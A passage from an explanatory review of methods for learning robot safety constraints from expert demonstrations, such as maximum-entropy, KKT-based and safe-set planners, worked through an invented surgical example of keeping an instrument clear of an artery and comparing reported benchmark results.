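1. The algorithm trains a policy to earn as much of the known reward as it can while staying where ζ is close to 1.
2. It runs the policy in a simulator and records the paths.
3. It adjusts ζ so that the experts' paths get higher values and the policy's own paths get lower ones.

The third step follows from the maximum entropy model. Let g(τ) be the gradient of log ζ(τ), which points the way a change in the weights raises the value of path τ fastest. The likelihood rises fastest when the weights move in the direction

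$$\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{expert paths}} g(\tau)\;-\;\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{policy paths}} g(\tau)$$

The two terms cancel when the policy behaves like the experts. In the artery example, the first policy's path goes straight through the vessel. No surgeon took that path, so ζ falls along it. The next policy's path shifts slightly to one side, and ζ falls there too. The path moves further outwards each round until it resembles the surgeons' paths.

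A regulariser, an extra term in the training objective, penalises values of ζ below 1. Like the stopping rule, it favours the smallest set of constraints that explains the data, and the engineer again has to choose its strength. Retraining the policy after every update to ζ would take very long, so Anwar and colleagues update ζ several times on the same recorded paths. They reweight the paths to account for the change in ζ and stop when ζ has changed too much.

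They tested the method only in simulation. In one test, a four-legged robot earned reward for travelling away from its starting point, but a hidden limit barred it from going below −3 on one axis. A new policy trained with the learned constraint matched the expert. So did one trained with a rival method, adapted from imitation learning, that trains a network to tell the experts' behaviour from the policy's. Anwar and colleagues then applied each constraint to a simple point robot and to the same four-legged robot with two legs disabled. Only the constraint from their method still worked. The rival's constraint led to no violations, but it forbade so much that the new robots earned less reward than robots that ignored the limit. Surgical robots would need this kind of transfer, because the limits would be learned from a surgeon's hand movements and have to hold for a robot that moves differently.

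The policy finds the limit by repeatedly crossing it, so the engineer also needs a simulator good enough to show which routes would earn a high reward. Such a simulator is hard to build for soft tissue. For settings where a simulator is hard to build, Anwar and colleagues name learning from recorded logs alone as future work.

The method also covers only limits that must never be broken. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) adapts the loop to limits on an expected total, which would suit heat from an electrosurgical tip. Its experiments include simulated robots and two datasets of recorded highway traffic.

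### Finding the limit from the bends in a path

Control engineers instead treat each demonstration as the solution of an optimisation problem and look for constraints that would make it optimal. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018), an early version of this approach, samples paths that score better on the objective than the expert's. If the expert is optimal, each of these paths must break a limit somewhere. The method then divides the space into safe and unsafe parts so that the demonstrations stay in the safe parts and each sampled path enters an unsafe one.

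Later work extracts more from each demonstration by using the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which a solution of a constrained optimisation problem normally has to satisfy. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) searches for constraint parameters under which every demonstration satisfies these conditions. As stated in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025), the conditions require the path to obey every constraint. Each constraint has a multiplier, a number that is never negative and is zero unless the path touches that constraint. The gradient of the cost and the constraint gradients, each weighted by its multiplier, must also sum to zero.

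In the artery example, let p be the position of the tip at step t, o the artery's centre and R the unknown keep-out radius. Let u be the direction of the step that starts at p, n the direction from the artery's centre to p, and λ the multiplier. If the surgeon minimises path length, the conditions are

$$u_{t-1}-u_t=\lambda_t\,n_t,\qquad \lambda_t\ge 0,\qquad \lambda_t\,\big(R-\lVert p_t-o\rVert\big)=0$$

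together with the requirement that no point lies closer than R. The first condition says that the path may turn only towards the artery, and that λ is the size of the turn. The last says that λ is zero wherever the tip is further away than R. So the path has to be straight except where it touches the circle, like a string pulled tight around a post.

If a surgeon goes straight to the 11 mm circle, follows it and leaves on a straight line, the path turns at points 11 mm from the centre, so λ is positive there and R must be exactly 11. A radius of 8 mm would not explain those turns. One demonstration is enough to determine the radius exactly, whereas the maximum entropy method had to compare many paths. The multipliers add up to about 1.16, so shrinking the keep-out radius by 1 mm would shorten the path by about 1.16 mm.

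A real surgeon starts to curve early and wobbles a little, so no radius satisfies the conditions exactly. Chou, Ozay and Berenson therefore penalise departures from the balance and touching conditions instead of strictly requiring them. *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Wang and Berenson, 2021) applies the same conditions without assuming a shape such as a circle, and also estimates how uncertain the boundary is.

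*Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (Papadimitriou and Li, 2023) shows that to recover straight-line constraints exactly in a linear system, the engineer has to know how many constraints there are and when the expert was touching each one. The expert must also have touched each line at enough points, spread out enough to determine it. Recovering a circle of unknown position and size likewise requires three points on its edge. But a recording doesn't mark when the surgeon was at a limit.

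Papadimitriou and Li's more general method does not need this information. It alternates between estimating the multipliers and estimating the constraint, and adds new constraints as long as they improve the fit. In simulation, its constraints were less conservative than those from an earlier KKT method, and the resulting policies were about as safe.

### Eight millimetres or eleven

The KKT conditions gave a limit of 11 mm in the artery example, but the true limit is 8 mm. The calculation was correct but relied on the false assumption that surgeons care only about path length. These surgeons also like to keep some distance from an artery.

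Suppose the surgeon also considers the risk of a slip. The penalty for this risk is 23 points at the 8 mm edge and falls to 37% of its value with each further millimetre of clearance (invented numbers, in the same units as path length). Passing at 8 mm then gives a total of 66.2 points, 43.2 for the path and 23 for the risk. The total is about 47.3 at 11 mm (46.2 + 1.1) and 47.8 at 12 mm (47.4 + 0.4). The best choice is to pass at almost exactly 11 mm.

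Two explanations fit the recordings equally well: either the surgeon wants a short path and must stay 11 mm away, or the surgeon wants a short path, dislikes risk and must stay 8 mm away. Both predict the same path, so more recordings of the same task would not separate them. The keep-out radius is identifiable, meaning that enough data would determine it, only if we already know the surgeon's true reward.

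The two explanations lead to different behaviour when a patient's only open route passes 9 mm from the artery's centre. The 11 mm limit rules the route out, while the 8 mm limit with a dislike of risk allows it when the alternative is bad enough. If the engineer gives the robot the 8 mm limit but leaves out the dislike of risk, it will run along the 8 mm edge every time, without the extra clearance the surgeons kept.

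Another, more dangerous gap in identifiability is that the recordings contain no evidence of a limit the surgeon had no reason to approach. Scobee and Sastry's grid method missed the banned diagonal move for this reason. In a patient, a second artery on the far side of the gallbladder may not be on an attractive route in any recorded operation. The algorithm would then have no evidence against entering it until a different task or different anatomy made that route attractive. Preferring the smallest set of constraints makes this worse, because the algorithm permits whatever the data don't rule out. An unnecessary no-go zone usually forces the robot to take a detour or leave the operation unfinished, but a missing one can lead it to injure an artery.

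### Several tasks and unknown rewards

Recordings of different tasks can narrow the range of possible radii. Suppose surgeons also clip a small branch 9 mm from the artery's centre, and the tip works there safely. This recording rules out every radius above 9 mm, whatever the surgeon's reward was. A method that forbids everything surgeons didn't do in one task will soon forbid something they do in another.

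*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes a multi-task method by Kim and colleagues in which each task has its own known reward and all tasks share one unknown constraint. The algorithm trains a policy for each task under the current constraint, then adjusts the constraint until the policies reproduce the experts' paths on all the tasks. Surgical data suit this method because dissecting, clipping and cutting around the same artery have different goals but must all spare the vessel. However, the method needs a reward for every task and cannot learn a limit that does not affect behaviour in any of them.

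In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023), Lindner and colleagues removed the need to know the demonstrators' rewards. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) describes their safe set as the convex hull of the demonstrations' average features, meaning every weighted average of them. Suppose one surgeon keeps a hot tip near a vessel for 2 seconds on average and delivers 40 joules of heat, while another takes 6 seconds and delivers 10 joules. If the true limit is a cap on some weighted sum of time and heat, and both surgeons obey it, then a policy that averages 4 seconds and 25 joules obeys it too, because its weighted sum is halfway between theirs. This holds whatever the weights are and whatever the surgeons were trying to achieve.

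The argument requires only that the surgeons be safe, not that they be optimal. But it establishes little about policies outside the mixtures. A policy with 3 seconds and 20 joules uses less heat than the mixture with the same time, but it falls outside the set because the method doesn't assume that heat is harmful. The guarantee also depends on the choice of features. If the features were the tip's average coordinates, mixing a path above the artery with a path below it would produce a point inside the artery. Because the method works with averages over many runs, it also cannot detect a rare injury that the other runs offset.

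The decision-tree method also works without knowing the expert's goal, and it doesn't need a simulator. The decision-tree paper describes Lindner and colleagues' method as unsuitable for its test environments because of the averaging. Any method that works from demonstrations alone has to draw its boundary around what experts did. In the artery example, this again gives a limit of 11 mm, but here the limit only keeps the robot within what experts demonstrated and doesn't imply that closer paths are harmful.

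### Inventing the unsafe examples

Recordings of surgeons contain almost no violations of safety limits. Anwar and colleagues' loop makes up for this by letting a policy commit violations in a simulator. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, 2026) instead generate the missing examples from the safe recordings. Their method, CF-KKT, combines the KKT conditions with invented alternatives to what the expert did.

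The method first trains a network on the demonstrations to predict the next state from the present state and action. It then takes 24-step stretches of the recordings and makes 64 altered versions of each by adding random changes to the expert's actions. The network predicts where each version would lead. The method scores each version by adding up the reward along the way, plus an estimate of the reward still to come from the end point. If a version scores higher than the expert's own actions, the method treats it as a violation and trains a second network, which represents the constraint, to mark it as unsafe.

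Zhang, Chou and Chiu prove that this reasoning is sound under strict conditions. If the expert performs as well as the limits allow, and the predictions and estimates are exact, a better-scoring alternative must break a limit at some step, because otherwise the expert would have taken it. In their tests on five simulated robots, between 92% and 100% of the selected alternatives broke the hidden limit.

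The main comparison was between CF-KKT and ICSDICE, an earlier method that learns constraints from fixed data alone. ICSDICE learned from 50,000 expert steps and 200,000 steps from other policies, some of which violated the limits. CF-KKT learned from only the expert steps. The table gives the average number of violating steps per 1,000-step episode over ten repetitions.

| Simulated robot | Hidden limit | ICSDICE | CF-KKT |
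|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant | Speed of four joints | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper | Angle of the foot | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| Half-cheetah | How far back it may go | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker | Forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 |

CF-KKT also earned more reward than ICSDICE on the second and third tasks and somewhat less on the others. The results varied widely between repetitions. On the half-cheetah, the standard deviation was 48.9 violating steps for CF-KKT and 58.9 for ICSDICE, so the advantage there is uncertain. SMODICE, an imitation method adapted to produce a constraint, had fewer violations on the walker (37.6) but earned much less reward. IQ-Learn, another imitation method, produces no constraint.

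CF-KKT, ICSDICE and SMODICE were compared in four simulated mazes with unknown obstacles, by measuring how far the learned unsafe area overlapped the real one, where 1 would be a perfect match. CF-KKT averaged 0.71, ICSDICE 0.43 and SMODICE 0.38. For every method, the 15% of positions with the highest scores were marked as unsafe, so the test rewards finding the right shape more than finding the right size. A planner using the learned maps spent 4% to 9% of its time steps inside the obstacles with CF-KKT and 14% to 21% with ICSDICE. Even a planner with the true map spent up to 6% there, because the controller cut across corners.

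The two parts of CF-KKT fail in opposite ways when used alone. With only the invented alternatives, the constraint network ranked safe and unsafe states well but rejected every step in the test data, because nothing in its training fixed the boundary between them. With only the KKT conditions, it accepted too many steps on four of the five robots, including 99% of the steps on the first task, where 77% were safe. With both parts, it accepted 68% of the steps on that task. The network learns which side of the boundary is unsafe from the invented examples, and it uses the experts' paths to learn how far the safe side extends.

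CF-KKT does not need dangerous data to learn the constraint, but the experiment still used some to train the policy for the five robots. To match the procedure of the earlier work, Zhang, Chou and Chiu trained the policy on the mixed dataset, which a surgical team would not have, after deleting the steps that the constraint marked as unsafe.

The limits that CF-KKT infers also include the surgeons' habitual margin. In the artery example, a path that passes at 9 mm is 44.1 mm long, 2.1 mm shorter than the recorded one. CF-KKT would score it higher and therefore mark it as unsafe, although the true limit is 8 mm. CF-KKT's prediction network also learns only from movements that surgeons made, but has to predict what happens after movements that they did not make. This extrapolation is small for an instrument in free space, but the network has no data for an instrument pressing on a vessel wall.

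### Wrong rewards and imperfect surgeons

A wrong reward can make the algorithm infer a limit that doesn't exist. In the three-route example, suppose that no artery blocks the straight route, but it requires an awkward wrist angle, which carries a three-point penalty that the engineer left out. The route's true reward is −7, so surgeons take it only 9% of the time, and the chance that none of ten does so is 0.39. Using the wrong reward, the algorithm still calculates this chance as 0.00002 and forbids the route with high confidence. It would be just as confident if surgeons avoided the route only because they had all learned the same habit from the same teacher.

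Zhang, Chou and Chiu tested the effect of an imperfect reward by replacing the true reward with a network trained to predict it. Violations rose from 54.3 to 133.5 steps per episode on the half-cheetah, and from 15.3 to 89.4 on the ant with limited joint speeds. The KKT conditions depend on how the reward changes when the robot moves slightly, and a network can predict the reward accurately while getting these changes wrong. When they also trained the network to match the changes in the true reward, violations fell on all five robots, to 51.1 on the half-cheetah. This training requires the true reward, though, and nobody has a formula for the reward a surgeon follows.

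The effect of experts' mistakes depends on the method. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm cannot forbid anything that appears in a demonstration, so if one of the ten surgeons slips and takes the straight route, the algorithm must permit that route. Scobee and Sastry list relaxing this as future work. The neural version is less sensitive to a single mistake, but its training settles when the policy visits each place as often as the experts do. If surgeons slip into a danger zone in one operation in a hundred, the learned constraint will tend to let the policy enter it at a similar rate. Unnecessarily long detours enlarge the no-go zone, because they make harmless shorter paths look unsafe.

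Marking mistakes in the video before training removes some of them from the data, but nobody can mark the surgeons' unstated preferences, because these affect every recording. It might help to record surgeons doing the same task under different instructions, moving the instrument as fast as they safely can in one set and as gently as they can in another. A true limit should stay the same across both sets, while a preference would shift.

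### Where researchers have tested these methods

None of the experiments in the table below involved a surgical robot or tissue.

| Method | What it needs besides demonstrations | Where its developers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Scobee and Sastry | Reward and a model of the environment | Simulated grid, 16 people walking |
| Chou, Berenson and Ozay | Cost and dynamics | Linear and nonlinear systems |
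| Anwar and colleagues | Reward and a simulator | Simulated grid and robots |
| *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* | Reward and a simulator | Simulated grids and robots, highway recordings |
| Papadimitriou and Li | Cost and linear dynamics | Simulated control tasks |
| Zhang, Chou and Chiu | Reward | Simulated mazes and robots |

The survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues lists autonomous driving, robot control and sports analytics as the field's most pertinent applications, but not surgery. One obstacle is that nobody knows the correct limits. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the exact limits human drivers obey are unknown, so recordings of real drivers cannot show whether an inferred limit is correct. They therefore set the limits themselves, trained simulated experts to obey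 them and checked whether each algorithm recovered them. Their benchmark can also include demonstrations that violate the limits.

Surgical researchers could run the same kind of test with human operators on a bench model, with engineers setting a hidden limit for the algorithm to find. The soft-model demonstrations of Su and colleagues already come close to this, because the engineers know the speed and workspace limits that their software imposed. A method that could not recover those limits from the recordings would be unlikely to find the margin a surgeon keeps around an artery.

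## How does a robot plan when the learned limits are uncertain?

The ten recordings in the artery example fit every keep-out radius up to 11 mm, so an engineer has to decide how the robot should treat places that no surgeon visited. One option is the minimal rule, which forbids only what the data show to be forbidden. Much constraint inference follows this rule by looking for the smallest set of limits that explains the demonstrations. The support rule instead keeps the robot within what the data show to be safe. Its name comes from the statistical term for the region that a dataset covers.

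### Forbid the known dangers, or allow the known paths?

The minimal rule works best when the experts had a reason to enter every dangerous place but stayed out. Each danger then appears in the data as a shortcut that no expert took, and everywhere else is safe. For example, if surgeons have dissected, clipped and cut on every side of a gallbladder, the robot can take a new route between two points that no recording connects.

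The rule typically fails on a danger that no expert was tempted to approach, such as the second artery on the far side of the gallbladder. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, describe a related failure. A network may give a step that nobody demonstrated a safety score of about 0.5, meaning the step may or may not be safe. The policy will still take that step if enough reward lies beyond it.

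The support rule works best when the robot repeats one task from nearly the same start to the same goal, because the recordings then cover everything the robot needs. It typically fails when the situation is new and the rule allows nothing useful, so the robot takes a long detour or stops.

It can also fail dangerously if the engineer measures distance from the recordings in coordinates that don't move with the anatomy. If the next patient's artery lies 5 mm higher, a recorded path that passed 11 mm above the artery's centre now passes only 6 mm above it.

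### Safe now, but not for long

A conservative safe set may leave out safe states, but every state in it must be safe. Checking that each state is harmless at that moment isn't enough to ensure this.

Suppose the tip is 11 mm from the artery's centre and moving straight towards it at 40 mm/s, and the motors can decelerate it at up to 200 mm/s² (invented numbers). It needs v²/2a = 4 mm to stop, so it will stop 7 mm from the centre, inside the 8 mm limit. The tip is still outside the limit at 11 mm, but braking can no longer prevent the violation. At 20 mm/s it would need only 1 mm to stop, and the same position would be safe. The state therefore has to include speed as well as position.

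A usable safe set S must be one the robot can remain in. If f(s,a) is the state that follows when the robot takes action a in state s, the condition is

$$\text{for every } s\in S \text{ there is an action } a \text{ such that } f(s,a)\in S$$

Control engineers call a set of states S control invariant if, from every state in S, some action keeps the robot in S. If the robot's movements are noisy, that action has to keep it in S whatever slip occurs.

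Computing such a set exactly requires an accurate model of the robot and the tissue. The states in successful recordings approximate the set without that model, because someone has already reached the goal from each of them.

### How far from the recordings?

A robot will never land exactly on a recorded state, so the support rule needs a tolerance. In the artery example, the rule could allow any position within a distance m of a recorded path. The closest path passes 11 mm from the artery's centre, so the tip can come as close as 9 mm if m = 2 mm, which is safe, but as close as 7 mm if m = 4 mm, which is unsafe.

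A planner that minimises path length will use any allowed space that shortens the path. With m = 2 mm, the shortest allowed path is 44.1 mm long and runs along the 9 mm circle, but with m = 4 mm, it is 42.5 mm long and enters the forbidden zone.

Safe recordings alone cannot determine m, because they don't distinguish the true limit from the surgeons' habitual margin. If the true radius were 10 mm, the recordings could look the same, but m = 2 mm would be dangerous. The recordings do suggest a lower bound, because m has to be large enough to bridge the gaps between neighbouring paths. An upper bound has to come from another source, such as a surgeon's judgement that a pass at 7 mm would be unsafe.

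### Planning with a known way to finish

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)*, built a planner that uses earlier successes in this way. It is a form of model predictive control, in which the robot plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step and then plans again. Before each movement, SAVED goes through these steps:

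1. It draws many candidate sequences of H actions and simulates each one several times with a learned model of how the robot moves. The model consists of five neural networks, each predicting a range of possible next states. The width of the range represents random slips, and disagreement between the networks shows where data are scarce.
2. It rejects a sequence if more than a fraction 1 − β of its simulations break a limit that the user has specified.
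3. It rejects a sequence if any simulation ends further than m from every state on an earlier successful run.
4. It scores the remaining sequences by how soon they reach the goal, draws new candidates similar to the best ones and repeats the process.
5. The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence, and planning starts again from wherever the robot ends up.

In symbols, the planner solves

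$$\min_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+H-1}}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}C(s_{t+i})+V(s_{t+H})\Big]\ \text{ subject to }\ \Pr(\text{no limit broken})\ge\beta,\quad \operatorname{dist}(s_{t+H},D)\le m$$

Here C is 1 for every step outside the goal and 0 inside it, and D is the set of states from successful runs. V is a learned estimate of the number of steps still needed to reach the goal after the plan ends. Without V, a planner that looks ten steps ahead would have no measure of progress towards a goal thirty steps away.

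Requiring the plan to end near D prevents short-sighted choices. Thananjeyan and colleagues compare such choices to those of a racing driver who plans a short stretch of road without considering the next bend. Earlier work in control theory showed that such a planner can always find a next plan and will improve from one round to the next if the dynamics are known and meet certain regularity conditions. SAVED learns the dynamics and only approximates the set, so Thananjeyan and colleagues leave safety guarantees to future work.

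The condition applies only to the end of each plan, so the robot may leave the allowed region on the way and cross a limit that nobody has specified. In the artery example, with m = 2 mm, the artery's centre is 9 mm from the nearest allowed point. A robot that moves 1 mm per step and plans ten steps ahead can get back from there to the allowed region within one plan, so the condition doesn't keep it out of the artery. An engineer who doesn't know the artery's limit has to apply the distance rule to every state in the plan.

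The set also grows because SAVED adds each successful run to D, which is how the robot improves on its demonstrations. But if the user's list omits the artery's limit, the robot can pass 9 mm from the artery in one round, count that as a success, and pass 7 mm from it in the next.

Checking plans by simulation can also miss risky ones. Suppose a plan has a 5% chance of breaking a limit. A planner that simulates it 20 times and accepts it only if no simulation breaks a limit will still accept it 36% of the time. Because the planner searches thousands of candidates for fast plans, it tends to find those whose risk the simulations happened to miss.

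### Tying knots and routing cables

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested SAVED on the da Vinci Research Kit. One arm had to wrap a thread around the other arm's instrument, while a hand-written program moved the second arm to grasp the thread and pull it through. The planner received only the positions of the instrument tips. It started from 100 hand-coded demonstrations with added noise, averaging 34 steps each. The known limit was to stay within 1 cm of the demonstrated path, and β was 0.8, so a plan could go ahead even if a fifth of its simulations broke that limit.

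In 50 training attempts, which took about an hour, SAVED tied the knot more than 75% of the time and occasionally broke the limit. Two comparison methods succeeded less than 5% of the time. One rarely broke the limit, and the other broke it in nearly every attempt. After training, SAVED tied the knot in all 20 trials, taking 21.9 steps on average.

In a second task, the robot had to trace a figure of eight, again within 1 cm of a reference path. The path crosses itself in the middle, and SAVED found a shortcut to the goal through the crossing. Every position on the shortcut was permitted, but the robot skipped part of the figure. The team split the path into two pieces and trained on each separately. A set of permitted positions does not specify the order in which a robot should visit them, so it could not stop a robot from cutting a duct before clipping it.

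In a simulated navigation task, the team varied the tolerance m. The robot barely explored and failed to make progress when m was too small, and it entered unsafe parts of the space when m was too large. The team could tune m by watching simulated robots fail, but a surgical robot can't be tuned this way on patients.

Measuring distance to every earlier state works only when a few numbers describe the state. *LS³* (Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to camera images. It compresses each image to 32 numbers and trains a classifier to predict whether a state belongs to a successful run. A state on a failed run gets partial credit if it led to a state the classifier scores as safe. Plans must end in states with a high enough score.

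Wilcox and colleagues compared LS³ with a version without the safe set. The table gives averages over all training runs in ten repetitions.

| Simulated task | Success without safe set | Success with it | Violations without | Violations with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a point round an obstacle | 82% | 99% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 74% | 87% | 24.7% | 10.2% |
| Pushing three blocks | 37% | 65% | 12.2% | 10.7% |

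The safe set raised success on all three tasks. It more than halved violations on the first two, but the difference on the third is within the margin of error.

A dVRK arm then had to pull one end of a cable to a target without letting the cable or the arm touch an obstacle. LS³ learned from 420 successful demonstrations and 150 recordings in which the arm followed a demonstration for a while and then moved at random. Over three repetitions, it became faster than its demonstrations. It succeeded more often and broke the limit less often than two other reinforcement learning methods, neither of which learned the task.

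LS³ ran 200,000 simulations before each movement on the cable task, simulating 2,000 candidate sequences 20 times each in each of five rounds. Thananjeyan and colleagues write in SAVED that this kind of search makes fast control difficult.

LS³ normally requires a score of at least 0.8 at the end of a plan. If no plan qualifies, it lowers the threshold to 0.64, then to 0.51, and so on until one does. This would be dangerous in a patient because the robot relaxes its safety standard when it is furthest from familiar states. A surgical robot could stop and hand over to the surgeon instead.

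Neither experiment used surgeons' recordings, and neither involved tissue. In both, the engineers already knew the limits.

### A range of possible limits

When a safety limit is uncertain, a planner can use a probability for each possible value instead of a single best guess. Bayesian inference calculates these probabilities by starting from a prior, the probabilities assigned before seeing any data, and updating it with the surgeons' recordings to give a posterior.

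In the artery example, suppose that all ten surgeons share the same habitual margin and that, before seeing the recordings, an engineer considers any margin from 0 to 6 mm equally likely. The surgeons passed at 11 mm, which is the keep-out radius plus the margin, so the radius is equally likely to be anywhere from 5 to 11 mm. The engineer can choose how sure to be that the robot's limit is at least as strict as the true one.

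| Chance that the limit is strict enough | Keep-out radius | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.0 mm | 43.2 mm |
| 80% | 9.8 mm | 44.9 mm |
| 95% | 10.7 mm | 45.9 mm |
| 100% | 11.0 mm | 46.2 mm |

Adding the recording of surgeons clipping a small branch at 9 mm narrows the range to 5–9 mm and lowers the 95% limit from 10.7 to 8.8 mm.

The posterior depends heavily on what the engineer assumes about surgeons. Suppose the model instead treats each surgeon's margin as an independent draw from an exponential distribution with a mean of 3 mm, in which small margins are the most common. All ten surgeons would then be very unlikely to stay well away from the true limit. The true radius is 8 mm, but the model gives a radius of 8 mm or less a probability of about 1 in 22,000. The error is on the cautious side here, but the model puts almost all its probability on wrong values because it assumes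 that surgeons don't share a habit of keeping wide margins.

A neural network that represents the limits has too many weights to compute the exact posterior. VICRL, a method Liu, Luo and colleagues introduced with their benchmark, uses variational inference to fit a simpler distribution as closely as possible to the true posterior.

Papadopoulos and Vouros also describe three refinements by other researchers. Confidence-aware methods let the user set a confidence level and look for limits that are at least as strict as the true ones with that probability, as in the table. Uncertainty-aware methods separate randomness in the environment from a lack of data. This matters in surgery because more recordings can make up for missing data but cannot remove randomness such as an instrument slipping. Multi-modal methods allow different experts to follow different limits. That would suit surgeons who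 disagree about the right margin, though someone would still have to choose which surgeon's limit the robot follows.

### Limits from video, with a margin for error

Even a correctly inferred limit needs extra room, because the robot will not move exactly as planned. In *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) infer limits from video and then compute how much room to add. Their software picks out keypoints, which are recognisable spots on objects, and tracks them in three dimensions using a depth camera. The method then applies the KKT conditions to the distances between keypoints and object centres, and to the angles of lines between keypoints.

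The method starts with a long list of possible limits and keeps one only if a demonstration touches it and loosening it makes the demonstrations noticeably harder to explain. This is a form of the minimal rule.

When planning, the robot keeps each tracked point p at a distance from the obstacle's centre c of at least

$$\lVert p_t-c\rVert \ge \theta + r_t$$

where θ is the learned clearance and r is the furthest that accumulated prediction errors could push the point off its planned path at step t. The team estimates the size of these errors by testing the learned motion model on recordings that it has not seen.

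The size of r depends on how well the robot corrects its errors. Suppose, for illustration, that the model is wrong by up to 0.2 mm at each step. Without correction, the errors could add up to 2 mm over ten steps, so a robot that must stay 8 mm from the artery would have to plan to stay 10 mm away. If the robot removes half of the accumulated error at each step, the total never exceeds 0.4 mm, so it can plan to stay 8.4 mm away.

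Qiu and colleagues add a separate margin for errors in the learned clearance, because the camera may misplace the keypoints. In one rope test, they shifted the tracked positions by up to 5 mm. The combined margin for camera and model errors raised the required clearance from 380 to 393 mm. They used illustrative values for the quantities in the calculation that they could not measure, so the 13 mm margin is only an example and doesn't guarantee safety.

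Tests of the system used a small wheeled robot and an industrial arm that moved cups, a rope and a hammer. All 26 trials on real robots satisfied the learned limits and reached the goal. But each task had only five or six trials, and five trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 45%. In simulation, 92 of 100 trials with the rope avoided the obstacle.

On the real robots, the learned clearances were wrong by 4 to 45 mm. The clearances in these experiments ran to tens of centimetres, but these errors would make an 8 mm limit useless. Accuracy also depends on the camera. When the team added random errors of about 10 mm to each keypoint coordinate, the learned clearance was off by 15 mm. Yee and colleagues had errors about as large when locating an instrument in endoscope video.

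The learned clearance also seems to be larger than the demonstrator needed. K-VIL, a method that imitates movements, kept to the learned clearance in only 18% of 1,000 simulated runs with the wheeled robot, but it avoided the actual obstacle in 99.7% of the runs. A planner that enforced the learned clearance would have rejected most of the runs that avoided the obstacle.

Qiu and colleagues also used the method to recover the limits for tying a simulated knot, but not to tie it. The method correctly divided the demonstration into forming a loop, threading the end and tightening. It also chose the correct sequence of stages from three options, though the next-best option fit the demonstration less than 1% worse. A difference that small would be weak evidence for a rule like clipping before cutting.

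### What caution costs

Papadopoulos and Vouros's method, SafeQIL, makes the policy pessimistic wherever it has no demonstrations, instead of inferring limits. It builds on Q-learning, which estimates Q(s,a), the total reward the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

A second network estimates the probability φ that a state resembles the demonstrations. The reward for each step is a mixture of the task reward r and a penalty for unfamiliarity:

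$$R=\varphi\, r+(1-\varphi)\log\varphi$$

For a step with a task reward of 1, R is 0.89 if φ is 0.9, 0.15 if φ is 0.5, and −1.97 if φ is 0.1. SafeQIL also discourages assigning a higher value to an action in an unfamiliar state than to the demonstrator's action in the most similar recorded state. This makes large rewards in unfamiliar states less attractive, and the policy learns to return to familiar states if it strays.

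Judging each step separately avoids a problem with methods that multiply safety scores along a whole path, such as the method of Anwar and colleagues. If each of 100 steps scores 0.95, the product is about 0.006, so the method treats the path as forbidden although every step looks fairly safe.

Papadopoulos and Vouros compared methods on four simulated tasks with wheeled or sliding robots, using 40 demonstrations that a person recorded with a keyboard. Each cell in the table gives the average reward, then the average safety cost, which adds up violations over a run. The unconstrained method optimized reward without safety limits.

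| Task | Unconstrained | VICRL | SafeQIL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among obstacles | 27.5 / 49 | 21.9 / 63 | 5.3 / 34 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle inside a boundary | 58.8 / 392 | 26.3 / 5 | 27.1 / 29 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Press buttons | 19.5 / 299 | −14.1 / 35 | −3.8 / 70 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push an object | 1.5 / 245 | −9.1 / 56 | −0.6 / 57 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL cut the safety cost by 30% to 92% compared with the unconstrained method, but it lost more than half of the reward on every task. VICRL did best on the boundary task, which has one simple limit. On the first task it had more violations than the unconstrained method, and on the last two its reward fell sharply. Results on the button task varied widely, and SafeQIL's safety cost there averaged 70 with a standard deviation of 73.

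The human demonstrator had no violations on any task and got more reward than SafeQIL on three of the four, so safety and success are compatible on these tasks. The learned policies lost reward because they did not distinguish harmless unfamiliar states from dangerous ones, and they still broke limits that the demonstrator had kept.

When Papadopoulos and Vouros used two, four or eight times as many demonstrations, nearly all the methods did worse. They suspect that the person who recorded the demonstrations changed strategy between sessions, so the larger sets contained conflicting ways of handling the same situation. Pooled recordings from many surgeons could contain far more disagreement than one person's sessions at a keyboard.

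A low violation rate can also mean that the robot is doing very little. When Papadopoulos and Vouros removed the part of SafeQIL that favours demonstrated actions, the safety cost on the first task fell from 34 to 8, but the reward dropped from 5.3 to −3.7. Wilcox and colleagues saw the same pattern on the block-pushing task, where a rival method broke limits in 3.3% of runs, compared with 10.7% for LS³, but succeeded less often. They explain that the rival method seldom got close enough to the danger to break a limit.

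A surgeon can take over when the robot finds no permitted plan, so much of the downside of caution is the extra time it takes from the surgeon. In an invented example, the widest route past the artery leaves between 8 and 12 mm from the artery's centre, with every value equally likely across patients. A robot with the 10.7 mm limit from the Bayesian example would hand over in 68% of operations, and one with the 9.8 mm limit in 45%. The recording of surgeons working at 9 mm would let the robot use the 8.8 mm limit and hand over in 20%, at the same 95% confidence as the 10.7 mm limit.

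## How can a policy be trained without dangerous trial and error on patients?

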